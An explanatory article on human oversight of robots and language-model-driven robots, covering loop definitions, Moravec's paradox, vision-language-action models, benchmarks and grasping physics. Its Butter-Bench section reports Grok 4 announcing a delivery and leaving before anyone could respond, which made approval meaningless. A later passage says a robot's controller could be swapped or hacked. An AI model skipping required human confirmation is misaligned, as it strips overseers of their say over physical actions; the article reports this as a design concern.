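# Human oversight of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world

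## What human oversight of a physical machine consists of

Human oversight of a robot consists of the arrangements through which people direct, approve, watch, correct or stop a machine that acts on physical things. The machine may be a pair of arms on a bench, a warehouse truck, a driverless car or a humanoid. The common claim that such machines will need oversight for the foreseeable future is hard to judge, because "oversight" covers everything from operating a joystick to reading logs once a week, and because people who agree with the claim often have different reasons for it.

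### One robot and one table

In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a paper on robot training, a two-armed robot clears bowls from a table. The right arm picks up a green bowl and passes it to the left arm, which puts it in a drying basket. The arms then do the same with a blue bowl, stacking it on the green one. Throughout, cameras photograph the scene and sensors in the joints register where each arm is. A program called the policy, usually a trained neural network, turns those readings into the next few movements. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras photograph the changed scene, and the cycle repeats. This happens fast. In *STEAM*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on table clearing and three other chores from recordings that run at 20 frames a second.

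The bowl task typically fails because the right gripper misses the rim of the blue bowl, or because the left gripper takes too shallow a hold during the handover and the bowl drops when the right one lets go. A clearer instruction would not prevent either failure. Roboticists call the connection between a system's words or symbols and the objects, forces and events they refer to grounding. In this task, the robot has to connect the word "rim" to the edge of this particular bowl, at its current height and in the current light. Embodied competence is the further ability to produce a physical result with a body, rather than describe or plan it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land. A robot that finds the right rim but grips it badly has grounding but lacks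 embodied competence.

A slower cycle runs around this fast one. It decides what to clear and in what order, and checks whether the last step worked. For the robot in the *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), clearing a table meant packing leftover food into a box, putting utensils into a tub and rubbish into a bin, and driving its base from one container to the next. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the slow cycle among a planner, an executor and a verifier, and tests robots in 50 simulated household layouts. Policies that could handle objects still struggled to identify which tasks needed doing when nobody supplied a list. Adding a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the results substantially, but performance fell again in the real home.

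### Where a person can enter

The most complete form of human intervention is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance directly controls the robot's movements in place of the policy. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* puts such direct control, as in remote surgery, at one end of a range. At the other end are the Mars rovers, whose operators write a program each day that runs for the whole day. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* describes two arrangements in between. Under shared control, the operator keeps steering while software adjusts the input, for instance by holding a carried object at a fixed angle. Under supervised control, the operator occasionally gives the robot a whole task, and the robot controls its own movements.

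A person can also let the robot do the moving but decide whether it may start. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), the operator of a robot arm for collecting lunar rocks selects a rock by looking at it, and the arm stays still until the operator confirms the target. Our table robot could likewise wait for confirmation before picking up a half-full glass. This kind of approval covers only what the person sees. Someone who approves "put the blue bowl in the basket" doesn't learn how deeply the robot will grip the bowl.

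In remote assistance, a distant person gives the machine advice or a decision, and the machine carries it out using its own control. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervising remote robots intervened by placing waypoints, positions for the robot to head for. Their preferences suggested a need for both interventions started by the person and requests for help from the robot. The person a robot is serving can also intervene. Testers of *Robix* (2025), a model for robot planning and conversation, called out "I still need it" while the robot was putting a glass into the tub.

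Oversight also includes watching a robot with the power to step in. An intervention is any moment when a person takes over, corrects or restarts a robot that was acting by itself. In the recordings of Liu and colleagues, an operator takes over when the policy is about to fail. Some of this work requires a person in the room. *HELP* (2026) describes a training operation in which two people supervise twelve robots. One wears a virtual-reality headset and steers whichever robot is in trouble. The other walks the floor, watches the robots, forces a takeover with a portable keyboard, and puts objects back in place when a robot has halted and is waiting for a reset.

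Oversight can also come after the event, when someone reads logs or audits a sample of runs. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of this kind of review. Reviewers can change what the system does in the future, but they can't undo physical damage it has already caused.

These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to its result by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They illustrate this with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one step, the computer acts if the human approves. On the next, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time.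 If a robot's supervisor has fallen asleep, the robot stands still under the first rule but moves under the second.

By this test, a mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, so it may never stop anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, report that users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to them. They write about software agents, so for robots this is a reasonable worry but not yet a finding. They also trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields in which the human had different roles. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise force, and in machine learning to supply training signals. A teleoperator who rescues a slipping bowl fills two of these roles at once, by preventing a breakage and producing training data.

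One person can hold several of these positions towards the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route but can be overridden, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The owner might still oversee the braking in advance by setting its sensitivity. Whether a robot has a human in the loop therefore depends on the action.

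### Moravec's paradox

A machine can plan how to clear a table and then fumble the bowl. This fits an old observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa. The observation is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who stated it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Programs for pure reasoning were then performing about as well as college freshmen. By the time he wrote, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess, but robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

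His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it poorly by any absolute measure. They overlook their skill with objects because everyone has it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends part of this. He argues that for a skill to be hard to automate, it must be old and natural selection must also have rewarded getting better at it. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is also old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil also estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have encoded the skills in the genome and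 can only have produced a brain that learns them within a lifetime. This supports optimism about robots as much as pessimism, since a machine might also learn what a brain learns, given enough data and a good enough method. Erdil treats the paradox as one signal among many, and expects the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons to resist automation longer than programming.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is harsher, objecting in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He argues that researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they appear to support the paradox whether or not it is true. He also notes that deep learning transformed computer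 vision around 2012, although it had been a standard example of a problem that would stay hard. In his view, people who rely on the paradox to expect slow progress in robotics are taking false comfort.

The objection succeeds against Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule, but it does less damage to his comparison within one job, between choosing a chess move and moving the piece. Moravec did not think the gap was permanent. He expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he tentatively predicted the first general-purpose robots for 2000 to 2010, but they did not arrive in that decade. His paradox is an observation about where machines have had trouble, not a law that predicts when they will overcome it.

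### What physical action adds

Some physical accidents happen too fast for a supervisor to intervene. A software agent can wait an hour for approval and find the file unchanged, but a bowl that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Stopping a robot can also cause harm. An arm that halts abruptly with a tray of glasses may spill them, and a walking robot that loses power falls. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Scientific American, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. For the fastest dangers, engineers rely on safety functions, automatic protections such as speed limits and protective stops that work independently of the policy. Human oversight of these dangers consists of setting the protections in advance.

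Physical mistakes are also hard to undo. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that there is no general physical equivalent of restoring a software snapshot. Materials spill, deform and wear, sensors drift out of calibration, and two nominally identical machines may need different movements to carry out the same instruction safely. They acknowledge that the difference from software is one of degree, since an agent working on live accounts also affects other people's money and reputation. Still, a programmer can test actions in an exact copy of the system and then discard it. The closest equivalent for a kitchen is a simulation, which lets a robot practise thousands of times faster but misrepresents friction, soft materials and light.

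Real trials take time and wear out hardware, and someone has to tidy up after each one, which is why *HELP* has a floor operator. Mao and colleagues rebuilt a real home in simulation, then collected demonstrations by teleoperating a robot in the real home. They replayed these demonstrations in the simulated copy, where a coding agent generated more examples from them.

The last difference concerns consent. The restaurant accepted some risk when it bought the table robot, but the guest's child who reaches for the glass at the same moment as the gripper did not. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people who delegate a task from those it affects, and argue that those affected need their own ways to be notified, to object and to obtain a remedy. Giving the manager an approval button does not provide the child with any of these.

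### Two grounds and two forms of the claim

The dropped bowl supports one argument for oversight, that the machines are not competent enough. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, describes partial human control as a practical way to limit failures, including physical dangers. Progress could remove this reason for oversight, but experts disagree widely about when. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". In September 2025, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

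The example of the child at the table supports the other reason for supervision, which is that someone must answer for physical harm. A better grip makes harm rarer but doesn't settle who must pay for it or explain it. Accountability may, however, require less supervision than its defenders assume. The owner of a lift, for example, is still responsible for an accident even though the lift runs without an attendant. The extent to which the law also requires a person at the controls is a separate question.

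The claim also has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, a person must control or approve what the robot does. This is already false of robots in general, since people buy tens of millions of machines a year that vacuum floors and mow lawns without anyone approving their turns. It remains a serious claim about robots that handle varied objects among people. A fleet of table-clearing robots would be evidence against it if they worked for months in restaurants they were not trained in, with nobody steering them or approving their actions, and broke and injured no more than human staff do. An independent party would have to do the counting and include every time a person rescued a robot, because twelve robots supervised by two people can look fully autonomous on video, and a single flawless run is little evidence of the failure rate.

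Such a fleet would refute the competence argument for the strong form. Someone could still insist on approval for accountability, so that a person has made the decision and can be held responsible for it. Evidence against that argument would come from legal and institutional cases in which no one had approved the harmful movement, yet responsibility was clear and the injured person received a remedy.

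The weak form of the claim requires only that a person be reachable. This is more plausible, but it risks being empty because someone can always be reached eventually. To avoid this, the claim must set a time limit and require that the person who answers have the information, authority and means to act. Operators could then test it by closing the help line for part of a fleet, under controlled conditions, and checking whether stranded robots, damage and injuries increase. If they did not, the weak form could no longer be justified on grounds of competence. It could still be justified on grounds of accountability, unless people harmed by a robot fared just as well with nobody on call. That is harder to imagine, because after an accident someone has to secure the machine, speak to the injured person and decide whether the rest of the fleet keeps running.

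## How language models are made to move robots, and what does not carry over

A language model outputs text, while a robot's motors need a stream of numbers. Engineers have connected them in two main ways. In one, the language model only plans or writes code, and other software moves the robot. In the other, engineers retrain the model on recordings of robots until it outputs the movements itself. The competence argument depends on which of the model's abilities still work when the task is physical instead of on a screen.

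### SayCan and RT-2

In April 2022, researchers at Google released SayCan, which used a language model to pick the steps of a household job from a fixed list of skills. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model could list "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill" as steps for cleaning a spill, and had learned enough from text to rule out using a placemat as a rag. For each skill, SayCan multiplied the language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step by a separately trained estimate of the chance that it would succeed from the robot's current position. If no sponge was within reach, "pick up the sponge" might score high on usefulness but close to zero on feasibility. Other programs then carried out the skill with the highest product.

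The designers needed the feasibility estimate because a language model working from text alone has no information about what is in front of a particular robot. They also needed every skill to be built in advance. Robots turned out to be limited more by producing the movements than by choosing the steps.

In 2023 another Google team removed the list of skills. It took a language model that could already read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. This model, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. It could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for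 many tasks that involve handling objects.

Later VLAs are smaller for that reason. π0, the first from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. But the small language models inside such systems lack the breadth of the largest ones. Understanding Robots points out that they therefore can't be relied on to plan far ahead or to cope with new settings.

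### One cycle of π0.5

Physical Intelligence has a newer model, π0.7, but π0.5 is publicly available and well documented. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used the model to control two-armed wheeled robots, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Suppose someone tells such a robot to put the dishes in the sink.

The cycle starts with three inputs: images from four cameras (one on each wrist and two between the arms), a text instruction, and the robot's own configuration. The configuration consists of 18 or 19 numbers for joint angles, grippers, torso height and base speed, which the program converts into text. A large neural network then cuts the images into patches and encodes the patches, words and numbers in a common format. The network began as an ordinary vision-language model trained on web data, so it already connects the word "plate"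 with how a plate looks.

Before the robot moves, the network outputs a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller module, the action expert, then produces the movements. Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities, which in words is:

P(subtask and movements, given observation and instruction) = P(subtask, given observation and instruction) × P(movements, given observation and subtask)

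The last term leaves out the original instruction. Once the network has chosen the subtask "pick up the plate", the arms move according to the camera images, the joint positions and those four words. If the person said to leave the cracked plate alone, that request protects the plate only if the network takes it into account when it words the subtask. A supervisor can, however, read the subtask and even overrule it. Black and colleagues used this in training by having expert users choose a robot's subtasks in real time as it did chores, while the learned policy controlled its movements.

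The action expert produces movements by removing noise, a method called flow matching. To train it, the researchers mix a recorded block of movements *a* with random noise *ω* in the proportion τ*a* + (1 − τ)*ω*, and have it predict the difference *ω* − *a*. The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1. On the robot, the action expert starts from pure noise and corrects it in ten steps to produce a smooth block of movements. Movements can also be output one token at a time, as a language model outputs words. Black and colleagues use that method in the first stage of training, where it is efficient, but it is too slow on a live robot.

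The finished block contains 50 sets of targets for each second of movement. Each set gives positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and speeds for the base. Simple controllers move each joint towards its target. The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle repeats. The subtask changes less often than the movements.

While a block plays out, the robot acts on images taken before the block began, so a plate that starts to slide does not affect the plan until the next block. There is also no trajectory planner or collision detector between the network and the motors. If the arm's path crosses a child's hand, either the network must respond correctly to the images or a separately added safety function must stop the arm.

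### What pretraining supplies

Black and colleagues tested the contribution of web data by removing captions, questions about pictures and object-finding examples from the training mixture. The test probably understates the total contribution, because the model still started from a web-trained network. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference on four household chores. But when the robot had to pick a named object off a kitchen counter, it did significantly worse with kinds of object that were absent from the robot recordings. Removing recordings of other robots hurt performance on both tests. The web data therefore helped the robot find the right object, but had little measurable effect on how well it handled objects.

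Comparisons between models show the same split. RoboDojo is a university-built benchmark whose simulated part has 42 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, briefly ranked first on it in September 2026, ahead of policies trained specifically for robots. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* broke the results down by task and found that Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise handling. The best specialised models were strong at precise handling and weak at tasks that needed knowledge. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks like inserting tubes into a rack, Astra might not have ranked first.

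Text and pictures contain a lot about what objects are called, what they are for, and the order of steps in a task. They show that sponges are for wiping and that people scrape the food off a plate before putting it in the sink. But they contain very little about how hard to press. Physical Intelligence, describing its robots' attempts at everyday chores, explains that peeling an orange requires keeping track of which parts are peeled while balancing forces to avoid damaging the fruit. Photographs of oranges don't include force measurements, and recipes don't give the exact moment when the peel starts to tear.

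π0.5 can't make up for this on the job, because its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch. A slip has to become visible before the model can respond to it. Weight can show up only indirectly, for instance when a joint lags behind its target.

### The symbol grounding argument

An older philosophical argument predicts something like this. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not only to the people reading its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary without knowing any other language. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a thing in the world. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He proposed connecting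 a basic set of symbols to the senses. A system that could already recognise horses and stripes by sight could then recognise its first zebra after being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

One could reply that Harnad was criticizing systems made only of symbols, and a VLA is not one. Training connects "plate" to photographs of plates, and "pick up the plate" to recordings of arms picking one up, which is fairly close to the grounding Harnad asked for.

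There is some evidence that camera images help some language models control robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera images in their robot tests with written descriptions from another model. Older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, performed better with the descriptions than with the images. The newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7 performed slightly worse with the descriptions, so they must have been getting information from the images that the descriptions left out.

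Mishaps in the same study show that this grounding is only partial. Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot around an office, using a camera image with a crosshair drawn on it. It identified a small bin ahead but concluded that the way was clear because the bin was to the left of the crosshair. It had not accounted for the robot's width. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table, found its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass. Someone had to stop the robot that time too. In both cases the model identified the object correctly but misjudged where it was.

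A defender of Harnad could add that a photograph of a wet glass doesn't capture how slippery it is. Recorded movements supply some of what photographs lack, but π0.5 learned from positions without forces, so it had little to associate with a word like "gently" except slower or smaller movements. Whether or not this amounts to understanding, a supervisor needs to know which instructions a robot is likely to get wrong. On this evidence, instructions about contact and clearance deserve more suspicion than those about what an object is.

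### Project Fetch

A language model that writes the robot's software avoids much of this difficulty, because it is working with code. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how Anthropic tried this in August 2025 with two four-legged robots, a beach ball and eight employees with little robotics experience. The organisers randomly assigned four employees to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that could not. The teams drove the robot with its handset, connected their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a laser range sensor), and wrote a program to control it. The last task was to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

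The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where there was plenty of online information but some of it was wrong. The team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the other team's program streamed live video and was easier to use.

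The Claude team made a simple arithmetic mistake and told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser, who was standing close by, had to grab the robot and switch it off before it hit anyone.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a repeat in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that had not. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

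It still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. After some practice, people with a handset could nudge the ball home by quickly seeing that it was drifting, relating the drift to their last push and adjusting the next one. The two human teams had also failed to program the robot to do this, although a colleague with more robotics experience later succeeded.

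Ilie and colleagues caution that none of the tasks involved the lower levels of robot control, such as developing a policy that drives the joints, and that the robot came with software that already let it walk. But they think it very likely that current versions of Claude could fetch the ball with more time and additional scaffolding, meaning extra software and tools around the model. The original experiment had only two teams, on one day, made up of staff who use Claude every day and may have been unsettled by losing it. Anthropic was also testing its own product both times. The speed-up is so large that these limitations cast little doubt on it, but it is a speed-up in software work.

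In the repeat, a researcher still plugged in the laptop, approved the model's commands and approved each move to the next task. This kept a human in the loop, but the researcher was approving code rather than the robot's individual steps.

### Direct control by a language model

In a study Anthropic published a few weeks later, Berman and colleagues gave twelve language models several kinds of access to simulated robots. Depending on the access, a model could set the forces in the joints, write a Python program, train a new policy or direct an existing one. The kind of access mattered as much as the choice of model. When models controlled each movement of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a VLA built for such work, scores 86% on the same benchmark. The language models did poorly partly because they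 had trouble locating objects. A movable cursor that showed which object was under it and how far away it was raised the best model's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. That model was Claude Mythos Preview.

Legged robots need faster control. Controlling one directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed. Even with these pauses, no model got a fallen humanoid to stand up.

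In one experiment, language models supervised MolmoAct as it controlled a robot arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model made the results worse than when MolmoAct worked alone. Mythos Preview worsened them more than two older Claude models did, because it overrode good movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, some of the stronger language models sometimes succeeded. With the models of mid-2026, a company that replaced its human supervisors with a language model might get better results on unfamiliar jobs but worse results on routine ones.

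GPT-6 Astra was released two months later and was much better at simple handling. Robocurve, an independent tester of robot models, found that Astra succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra specified the gripper's positions itself, but it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. Claude Opus 5 was also slow in a test that involved removing a sheet of paper covering a bowl and putting the block inside. It took seven minutes, while a specialised model took about seven seconds.

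In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that people should start thinking of language models as users of robots, just as the models already use calculators and web browsers. Researchers used to object that the models were too slow, had poor spatial sense and lacked physical understanding. He thinks these objections are weakening, though he concedes that delay and unreliability remain problems, especially where safety is at stake.

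Isola's more original point is that the ability could spread by software update. At present, putting intelligence into a robot is a deliberate engineering project for each type of machine, but a language model in the cloud needs only access to the robot's sensors and motors. He adds that the connection could also be open to hackers. This is awkward for oversight, because a robot whose makers assessed it with one controller could acquire another overnight.

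The newest results come from a simulation by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. Language models drove a virtual humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks while a separate controller kept it upright. Laurente-Ticong reported in late November 2026, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1.

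The scores include partial credit, which obscures how uneven the results were. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms, because the models did not get its fingers to close around it.

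Some of the slowness comes from how the model is allowed to command the robot. When Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, its median time to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the results suggest that today's delays are not a fixed property of language models.

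### Planning and physical judgement

A good plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to grip. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) isolated the planner by using a wheeled robot with no arm. Language models had to deliver butter in the offices of Andon Labs. This meant finding the packages by the door, using a "keep refrigerated" label to work out which one held the butter, noticing that the recipient had moved, waiting until someone had taken the delivery, and splitting a long route into short legs. Each model attempted each task five times.

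The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people who operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand, averaged 95%. Models often plotted a straight line to the target without accounting for walls. A Gemini version that Google had tuned for reasoning about physical space scored 27%, but five attempts per task are too few to say with much confidence that it is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

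Some failures were more social. No model noticed that the recipient was missing. In the waiting task, the models succeeded 10% of the time and the people 67%. Grok 4 announced the delivery and docked at its charger six seconds later. This matters for any rule that requires a robot to obtain approval, because a robot that requests confirmation and leaves before the answer comes gives the person no actual say. Designers who need the approval would do better to build the wait into the controller, where the model can't skip it.

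Sharrock and colleagues also saw a model try to take the robot down stairs until they told it that it had wheels. In another case, a model whose plan included the hazard drove up to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and fell over the edge.

These models date from 2025, and the full marks for warehouse navigation in November 2026 suggest that at least some of the spatial failures are becoming less common. Those marks don't measure whether a model notices that a person is absent or waits for a reply, which are different skills.

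Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, also from 2025, tests judgement about physical safety with questions instead of movements. Its developers generated hazardous situations partly from hospital injury reports, and ask a model whether an action would be undesirable. A high score would show that a model can recognise a danger in a description or a picture, but not that a robot under its control would avoid that danger. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models it was testing that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once.

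### The PhAIL picking benchmark

Dedicated robot models need their own test, preferably one that compares them with a person doing the same job with the same equipment. PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), which Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, is such a test. It reports measures that warehouse managers already use, including units per hour and mean time between failures (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

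*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes the rig and the first full results. A single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items from one bin to another, with one camera over its shoulder and another at its wrist. The items include rigid objects (wooden spoons), soft ones (towels), hinged ones (scissors) and small ones (batteries). None of the four policies could do the job without extra training, so Positronic trained each on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours' worth. For the human baseline, people teleoperated the same arm in 396 runs. When a policy controlled the arm, the operator didn't know which policy it was and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop.

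The main measure is a curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the time needed to place one item in the bin. It gives the probability that the item is in the bin within t seconds. The curve rises more steeply when the robot is faster and ends higher when it is more reliable. If an item falls outside the bins, lies on the table at the end or causes a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy sets T to infinity. These items keep the curve from reaching 100%, and the remaining gap is the rate of hard failure. A run that is only slow and reaches its time limit counts as unfinished, not failed.

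He summarises the curve as the average time per item, with each time capped at 240 seconds, so a hard failure adds 240 seconds to the total.

| Controller of the arm | Average time per item (s) | Throughput relative to a person | Runs ending in a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by teleoperation | 10.5 | 100% | not reported |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77.2 | 13.3% | 4.2% |
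| ACT | 100.9 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm and gripper, so clumsy hardware can't explain the gap. Someone picking by hand would presumably have been faster still.

The ranking of the policies is less certain. π0.5 and GR00T are statistically indistinguishable. ACT comes third on average time but first on the chance of beating the human on an item, because its fastest placements are very fast. Moving the cameras and bins changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GR00T and π0.5. Positronic used each developer's standard training recipe without tuning it, so a company deploying one of these policies could probably get better results from it.

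Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 earlier papers on real-robot policies, including the one on π0.5, and found that most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave confidence intervals. π0.5's success in unfamiliar homes is evidence that such a policy can generalise, but it gives little indication of how often a person would have to step in.

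## Grasping: forces, friction and unfamiliar objects

Most of what a robot does with an object starts with picking it up. Amazon has published detailed counts of its warehouse robots' successes and failures at this step. If robots still need people's help with it, they are unlikely to need less help with the pouring, folding and fitting that follow.

### From camera image to lifted object

To take a glass from a crowded shelf, a robot first needs a depth image, which records how far away each visible point is. Many depth cameras project a pattern of light and measure how surfaces distort it. Clear glass lets much of the pattern through and polished metal reflects it away from the camera, so both can leave holes or phantom surfaces in the image. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that came second in a 2025 competition for picking listed objects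 out of a full bin. In ten laboratory rounds, the robot retrieved an average of 68% of the objects. Its most frequent problems included poor depth data on transparent objects and confusion between similar items, such as black gloves and black T-shirts.

The robot then estimates the object's shape and pose (its position and orientation), although a T-shirt has no fixed shape to estimate. The camera sees only the object's near side, so the software has to guess the far side. When another object hides part of the glass, the software may merge the two into one object or miss the glass.

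Next, the robot chooses where to touch the object. The contact points have to be within reach, clear of obstacles and firm enough to hold, and an error of a few millimetres in the pose can put a fingertip on the rim instead of the wall. When the gripper closes, one finger usually touches first and pushes the object, so a tall glass may tip before the second finger arrives. A soft bag gives way and its contents shift.

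When the robot lifts an object, the points of contact take its weight. An object held far from its centre of mass swings round, and a tangled cable pulls nearby items up with it. The robot then checks what it is holding by camera, by weight or by how far its fingers closed. These checks can miss things too. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, report that an Amazon robot has trouble detecting whether it has let go of items 2 millimetres thick or less, because its jaws flex.

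### Friction, and a cup with no safe squeeze

Whether a grasp holds depends on friction. When a fingertip presses on a surface with force *N*, friction can resist a sideways force of up to μ*N*. The coefficient of friction, μ, depends on the two materials and on anything between them, such as water. To avoid slipping, the fingertip's total force on the surface must point within a certain angle of the perpendicular. The permitted directions form a friction cone, and the tangent of the angle is μ. The angle is about 27 degrees at μ = 0.5 and about 11 degrees at μ = 0.2.

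A grasp has force closure if the fingers can balance a push or twist from any direction while each presses only within its own friction cone, assuming they can press hard enough. With two fingers, an engineer can test this by checking that a line between the contact points lies inside both cones. Fingers at the centres of opposite sides of a box pass this test, but fingers at the centres of two neighbouring sides of a square box fail unless μ is above 1, because the line meets each side at 45 degrees. The fingertips also have to be soft enough to touch the box over a small patch, since two hard points can't stop it from spinning around the line between them.

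Force closure shows that some squeeze will work, but not how hard to squeeze. Take a cup of mass *m* that two fingers hold by opposite vertical sides, each pressing with force *N*. Friction supplies at most μ*N* on each side, and together the two sides must carry the weight *mg*:

2μ*N* ≥ *mg*, so *N* ≥ *mg*/(2μ)

A 0.5 kg cup weighs 4.9 newtons (N). Each finger must press with at least 4.9 N if the cup is dry and μ is 0.5, or at least 12.3 N if it is wet and μ falls to 0.2. If the cup is thin plastic that crushes at 10 N, the robot can hold it dry with any force between 4.9 and 10 N. When the cup is wet, any squeeze strong enough to hold it will crush it, however finely the robot controls its fingers. The robot has to hold it another way, such as by supporting the base or hooking a finger through the handle. Accelerating the cup upwards at 2 metres per second squared narrows the safe range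 further, because the minimum for the dry cup rises to 5.9 N.

Current research hands are easily strong enough to hold the cup. Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* puts their fingertip force at a few dozen newtons, compared with about 69 N for the average human pinch between thumb and finger. But the robot does not know how hard to press, because a camera does not measure μ or crushing strength directly. A network trained on many wet cups might recognise droplets and choose a different hold, but it would be inferring friction from appearance, and a film of washing-up liquid may not be visible. The robot can find out more only by touching the cup.

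### Ways to choose a grasp

The oldest method is analytic. A program takes a three-dimensional model of the object and a value for μ, then searches for contact points that give force closure with the most margin for error. This suits a factory, where engineers know the part and can measure the friction. A robot facing an unfamiliar object has neither the model nor the friction value.

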